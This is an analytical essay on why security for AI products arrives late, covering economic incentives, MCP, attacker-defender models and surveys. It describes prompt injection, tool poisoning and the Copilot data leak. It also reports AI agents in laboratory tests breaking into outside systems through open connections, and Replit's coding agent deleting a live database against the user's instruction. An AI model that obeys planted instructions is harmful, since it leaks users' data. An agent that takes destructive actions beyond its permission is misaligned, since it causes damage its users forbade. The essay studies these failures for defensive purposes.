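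Ignorance of the weaknesses explains little of the delay. Five of the six products in the table reached users after a public warning about the same kind of weakness, and Anthropic published its warnings about MCP on launch day. The lags are hard to rank because the fixes differ in strength. PyTorch took eight years to change its default, but the new default stops most malicious files. Anthropic improved its browser safeguards in three months, but they only make attacks less likely to succeed.

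### Who gains from early release and who pays

Anderson and Moore (2006) argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design, and that a system is most likely to fail when the people guarding it don't bear the losses. In the United States, banks generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff who had grown careless because nobody took complaints seriously.

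Buyers could punish careless sellers if they could recognise them. Anderson and Moore use an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car would sell at that price. Only bad cars remain on the market, and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers can't judge security either, so they won't pay extra for it. The example fits AI products well, because companies' reports on prompt injection differ too much for buyers to compare.

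Sellers also save money by waiting. A patch that costs $1 million to write costs $100 per customer if the product has 10,000 customers and $1 if it has a million. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models this mathematically. In the model, a firm gains by releasing a product with more bugs and repairing it once the market has grown, because the cost of a patch is fixed. When two firms compete, the one with the more valuable product enters the market earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, and spends more on patches.

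The browser agents fit this explanation best. Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI released theirs within about three months of one another, and a hijacked agent mainly harms the user. The laboratory tests fit only half of it, because Hugging Face and other outsiders suffered the break-ins but the laboratories were not rushing a product to market. OpenClaw began as a free program by one programmer, so early sales can't explain its weak defaults, though its users did reward features over safety.

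Hugging Face's behaviour counts against the explanation. A malicious model file would mostly have harmed the site's users, yet the company built a safer format, gave it away and helped pay for an audit.

### Repairing something that others depend on

A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, but also harder to change. Bucknall and colleagues describe practical obstacles to change, such as the cost of the work and the need to keep old software running. They also describe economic obstacles, which arise when a secure version brings each adopter little benefit until most others have switched. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, became a standard in 1998 and still serves only about half of internet users. DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the directory that turns site names into addresses, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10 percent.

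MCP already shows signs of the same problem. Its maintainers kept open registration as a fallback for older software. OX Security's proposed restriction on starting local servers would have stopped every existing server from launching until its author published a description file and client developers began checking it. The official catalogue of MCP servers leaves code scanning and protection against tool poisoning to later versions.

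Old security habits also persist in how MCP servers log in to other services. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials, 53% used fixed keys or personal tokens, which work for anyone who copies them, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Another survey it cites found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them still valid. Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP meets the conditions for a lasting security deficit, but do not claim to have measured one.

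Safetensors succeeded even though almost everybody had been using pickle, which suggests that widely used technology isn't always slow to change. Anderson and Moore explain that SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers securely, spread because it benefited each company that installed it, whatever other companies did. Safetensors likewise loaded models faster for anyone who switched.

Network effects also explain little about products with a single owner. Microsoft changed Copilot on its own servers without anyone else's cooperation, and OpenClaw's maintainers could have turned the sandbox on in any release. Even for MCP, part of the remedy needs no coordination, because developers replace AI models every few months and a model that resists poisoned tool descriptions protects its users without any change to the protocol.

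### Where no complete fix exists

Nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will never follow planted instructions. This explains why attacks on Copilot, browser agents and coding assistants return after each repair, and why tool poisoning still works. It doesn't explain the problems with model files, the open internet connections at the laboratories' contractor or the backlog of ordinary software flaws, because engineers knew how to fix all of these.

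Repairs can be slow even when a fix exists. *SoK* (2026), a study of how well AI can find software flaws, examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives companies 120 days to repair a reported flaw. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median stayed just under the limit, which suggests that deadlines influence repair times as much as the difficulty of the work does.

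Developers can also protect users even when the model itself remains vulnerable. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt publicly reported incidents as offline simulations and ran five current AI models in them, sometimes with a defence added. None of the models caused harm when the defence asked the user for confirmation or tracked where data came from. Defences that looked for particular wording in an action were weaker because some rephrased attacks got through.

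These protections make users answer more questions and limit what agents can do. The lack of a fix therefore explains why models can still be fooled, but not why Copilot's labels for sensitive files, OpenClaw's sandbox and Anthropic's auto mode are optional.

### When the attacker moves second

Defenders usually have to commit to a protection before attackers respond to it. In game theory this is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies this model to a race to find a single flaw.

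Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws, and a the attacker's effort. If the time each side needs is random, the attacker wins the race with probability a/(a + m). After a break-in, the defender repairs the damage at rate μ, so the attacker keeps access for 1/μ units of time on average. Each unit of access is worth v to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs c. The attacker's expected profit is

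(v/μ) × a/(a + m) − c × a.

In Majumdar and Chavan's baseline, m, μ and c are all 1 and v is 4, so the profit is 4a/(a + 1) − a. An effort of 0.5 gives a profit of 0.83, an effort of 1 gives 1, and an effort of 2 gives 0.67. The attacker does best with an effort of 1, which wins half the time.

The attacker gives up when m × μ reaches v/c, which is 4 here. In the table below, the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that an attacker has access.

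| Defence | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (m = 1, μ = 1) | 50% | 4.0 |
| Finding flaws twice as fast | 29% | 2.3 |
| Repairing twice as fast | 29% | 1.2 |
| Both twice as fast | 0% | 0 |
| Both twice as fast, but attacks cost half as much | 29% | 1.2 |

Faster repair helps more than faster discovery because it also shortens the break-ins that still happen. In the last row, a defence that had made attacks pointless fails 29% of the time once the attacker's costs halve, which is why cheap AI attacks are a concern.

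Even so, a defender may not want to stop every attack. Suppose that raising m by one unit costs 1.5 and raising μ by one unit costs 2. Doing nothing costs 4 in expected losses, and the cheapest defence that stops all attacks costs 3.43. The best choice is a smaller investment that leaves a one-in-three chance of a break-in, with a total cost of 3.03. But if the defender is a company that bears only a quarter of the loss because its customers bear the rest, its best choice by the same formulas is to spend nothing, and the chance of a break-in stays at 50%. Moving second helps the attacker, but in this example whether anyone pays for a defence depends on how the losses are divided.

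Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. The model also assumes the attacker knows exactly how good the defence is.

A second result of theirs fits Copilot closely. If there are 1,000 possible attacks and testers find one at random in each round, blocking all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average when each repair blocks only the attack found. It takes about 29 rounds when the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family. Microsoft mostly blocked one route at a time, whereas Google blocked a family by refusing to display outside images in Gemini for Workspace. If the number of possible attacks grows without limit, each attack may eventually be blocked while some other attack always remains.

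Attackers can study a defence before they act, which explains why adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 published defences and why malicious files and skills get past scanners. Safetensors is the clearest exception, because even an attacker who has studied the format cannot put instructions in it. This also doesn't explain the tests at Anthropic and Meta, where a connection was simply open.

There is also no clear evidence that attackers now respond faster. *SoK* found that, among flaws attackers used within 90 days, the median delay was two to five days every year from 2022 to 2026. VulnCheck's median has fallen, but it includes flaws that attackers took much longer to use.

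### Risks that nobody owns

In *Scaling Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen writes that cybersecurity relied for thirty years on three unwritten assumptions: sophisticated attacks are expensive, an account belongs to a person, and a human makes the important decisions. AI has weakened all three. Nguyen says they lapsed because "no one was assigned to revisit them", rather than because of a bad decision.

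One example is the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, where neither company had made sure that the internet connection was closed. Others are the abandoned MCP servers that coding assistants still install and the agent frameworks whose vendors rejected reports about tool poisoning.

Anderson and Moore describe why dividing responsibility sometimes undermines security and sometimes does no harm. If each family in a medieval city guards one stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch. Similarly, when an agent is connected to ten MCP servers, a poisoned description from one can make the agent misuse the tools of the other nine. Looking for flaws is different because everyone's effort adds up, so more testers make the software safer.

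MCP, however, has two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments and ultimate authority over the protocol, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They could require more of hosts, but the specification leaves consent and control over data largely to the host's developer and the user. PyTorch's maintainers also left the judgment to users in 2021, but they changed the default themselves in 2025.

The Copilot case counts against this explanation because Microsoft owned the product, the servers and the list of trusted domains, and still left Bing open as a relay. The OpenClaw case also counts against it, because the maintainers knew about the sandbox and deliberately left it off.

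### Old weaknesses in new products

A rival view is that AI agents have created few new security problems. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, by the marketing chief of the security company Mimecast, argues that an agent acts with an employee's access rights, so the danger is the familiar one of insiders with too much access. The article blames people for the open connections at Anthropic and Meta, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) puts Google's case in the same group.

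*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) supports part of this view. Most flaws that look specific to language models turned out to be ordinary ones, such as path traversal, in which an attacker uses a specially written file name to reach a restricted folder. But AI repair tools did worse on flaws that attackers can exploit only through a language model, so these may be harder to fix.

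Saying that a weakness is old is different from saying that better access control would have stopped it. The table considers both.

| Case | Older weakness involved | Would stricter access control have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Trusted servers that fetch any address | No, Copilot used the employee's own permissions |
| Browser agents | Little | No, the agent used the user's own logins |
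| MCP | Open servers, careless OAuth, unchecked addresses | For open servers, but not for tool poisoning |
| Coding assistants | Misused access tokens, changing packages | For Amazon Q and Nx, but not for planted instructions |
| OpenClaw | Services open to the internet, password-stealing programs | Partly, since a sandbox limits the damage |
| Model files | Files that run code when opened | No, a safer format was needed |
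| Laboratory tests | Open connections, shared credentials | Where the connection was open by mistake, but only partly at OpenAI |
| Flaws found by AI | Ordinary programming mistakes | No, users need patches |

The rival view fits past crimes better than it fits the unsolved problems. The thefts through postmark-mcp, the Nx packages and OpenClaw's fake skills relied mainly on ordinary malicious code. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites studies showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and tampered software packages, to sophisticated attacks on a model.

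Kodathala (2026) makes a stronger claim for access control in *aiAuthZ*, classing seven of the 11 failures in *Agents of Chaos* as failures to check who was asking or what they were allowed to do. *Agents of Chaos* is the study of OpenClaw agents whose setup Steinberger disputed. The classification is one person's reading, and Kodathala designed a gateway that makes those checks on a separate machine. In Kodathala's tests of eight attack scenarios, no attack got past the gateway with any of 15 models.

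But Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway can't recognise planted text that makes an agent misuse its user's legitimate permissions. It can only apply that user's general limits, such as a list of permitted web addresses. EchoLeak worked this way, since the employee was entitled to read everything Copilot leaked. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) makes the general point that an agent with legitimate access can still fetch too much or send data to the wrong tool. Identity-based controls don't determine what an agent should do with a file its user may open.

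### When early release is the right choice

Users also lose something when a company delays a release. If Microsoft had required Copilot's model never to obey planted text, it might never have released Copilot, and customers would have lost whatever use they get from it. In the published version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because it ignores part of the benefit customers would get from having the product sooner.

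Hosting also affects when sellers release software and how much of it they fix. *Patching the Cloud* compares software that customers run themselves with software that the seller runs for them, as Microsoft does with Copilot. In the paper's model, a seller that hosts its software bears more of the cost of defects, yet it profits most by releasing earlier, with more defects, and repairing a smaller share of them. This isn't necessarily bad for society, because in some cases the seller still removes more defects than is worthwhile.

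Early release is therefore easiest to defend when the seller can fix every copy at once, the possible harm is small or reversible, and the people at risk chose to take part. Anthropic's first release of Claude for Chrome, to a small group of users, came close to meeting these conditions. Its safeguards then still let more than one test attack in ten succeed, but few people were exposed, and the safeguards were much better three months later. OpenClaw met fewer of the conditions, because each user had to install the fixes and many did not know the risks.

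The argument fails when the damage falls on bystanders. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's hacking tests, so benefits to OpenAI's customers could not make the break-in a fair exchange. The argument is weaker for a protocol than for a single product, since thousands of other developers will soon depend on the first version. Sellers can also misjudge the harm. Programmers call the problems a shortcut causes later "technical debt", and *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, found that much of this debt in AI systems stays hidden until something fails.

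### How typical the cases are

All eight cases became known because something went wrong or a researcher showed that it could. Products that ship with good defaults rarely make the news, so the cases can't show how often security comes late. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that weak protection is common. It reports attacks on four AI agents, each of which had at least one serious flaw. Some of the protections described in their documentation did not match what the code did.

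Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of AI agents causing harm or serving an attacker between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept the 199 in which they could confirm the incident and trace the harm to the agent's own action. Researchers had staged 89 of these as demonstrations, 76 of which were prompt injections. Another 72 had caused real harm. Of those, 62 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections.

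The typical harmful incident was an accident. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although the user had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues recreated this with a project whose tests erased the live database, and made a second version whose tests used a temporary one. Across 108 such reconstructions, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Filters for planted instructions cannot catch these accidents because they involve no planted instructions. Keeping live passwords away from the agent helps, and a warning that named the danger and its consequence also helped.

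Only one of the eight cases, the laboratory tests, involves harm without an attacker, so the group overstates the role attackers have played so far. The real difference is probably smaller than 62 to two, because the owner of a deleted database notices at once, while a copied mailbox may leave no trace. Wang and colleagues also left out thefts that didn't depend on a decision by the agent, such as the one involving postmark-mcp.

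The laboratory tests have a rough base rate. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that the three incidents in Anthropic's first search came from six test runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs Anthropic reviewed. That rate excludes the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

### What surveys of organisations can show

Surveys cover organisations that never appear in incident reports. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), written for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports responses from 536 security and IT workers around the world and, separately, 57 senior security leaders. The 536 workers all came from organisations that were using AI or planning to. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Wiz and Zenity. Most of the 14 sell security products.

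The answers fit the explanation that nobody owns the risk. 76% of the workers said their team had some responsibility for governing AI, but only 36% reported a formal programme for managing its risks, almost the same as the year before. 63% said they could not see well enough where their organisation used AI models or what those models exposed. The survey also fits Anderson and Moore's point about buyers. Of the organisations that assessed outside suppliers' AI risks, 47% also trusted suppliers to manage those risks without an audit, up from 27% in 2025.

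Half of the leaders reported a formal programme, 14 percentage points more than the workers. Bromiley treats this as a real difference in perception, but the survey included only 57 leaders, so chance alone could move the gap by about 14 points either way. The security company Heimdal surveyed 1,000 British and American IT professionals and found a similar pattern. According to its press release on TechRound, 29% of American executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who managed that risk. The British figures were 18% and 11%.

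The attack figures are much less useful. In the SANS survey, 78% reported attacks that had used AI, but that includes 33% who only suspected it. The question also concerned criminals using AI, not attacks on the organisation's own AI products. Kodathala cites another survey in which 88% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, whereas Wang and colleagues found only 72 documented incidents of real harm worldwide in 22 months. Companies hide many incidents, but many suspected incidents must also have been harmless.

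Security vendors that sponsor surveys benefit when the results are alarming. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS AI-Focused Sponsorship Opportunities* promises sponsors more sales prospects and greater credibility. Respondents' budgets may also grow if their managers worry. These incentives don't make the answers false, but they are another reason for caution. Such surveys can show what security staff believe and which procedures they say they have, but not how often attackers succeed, whether organisations with a formal programme suffer fewer losses, or whether AI products are less secure than the other software those organisations buy.
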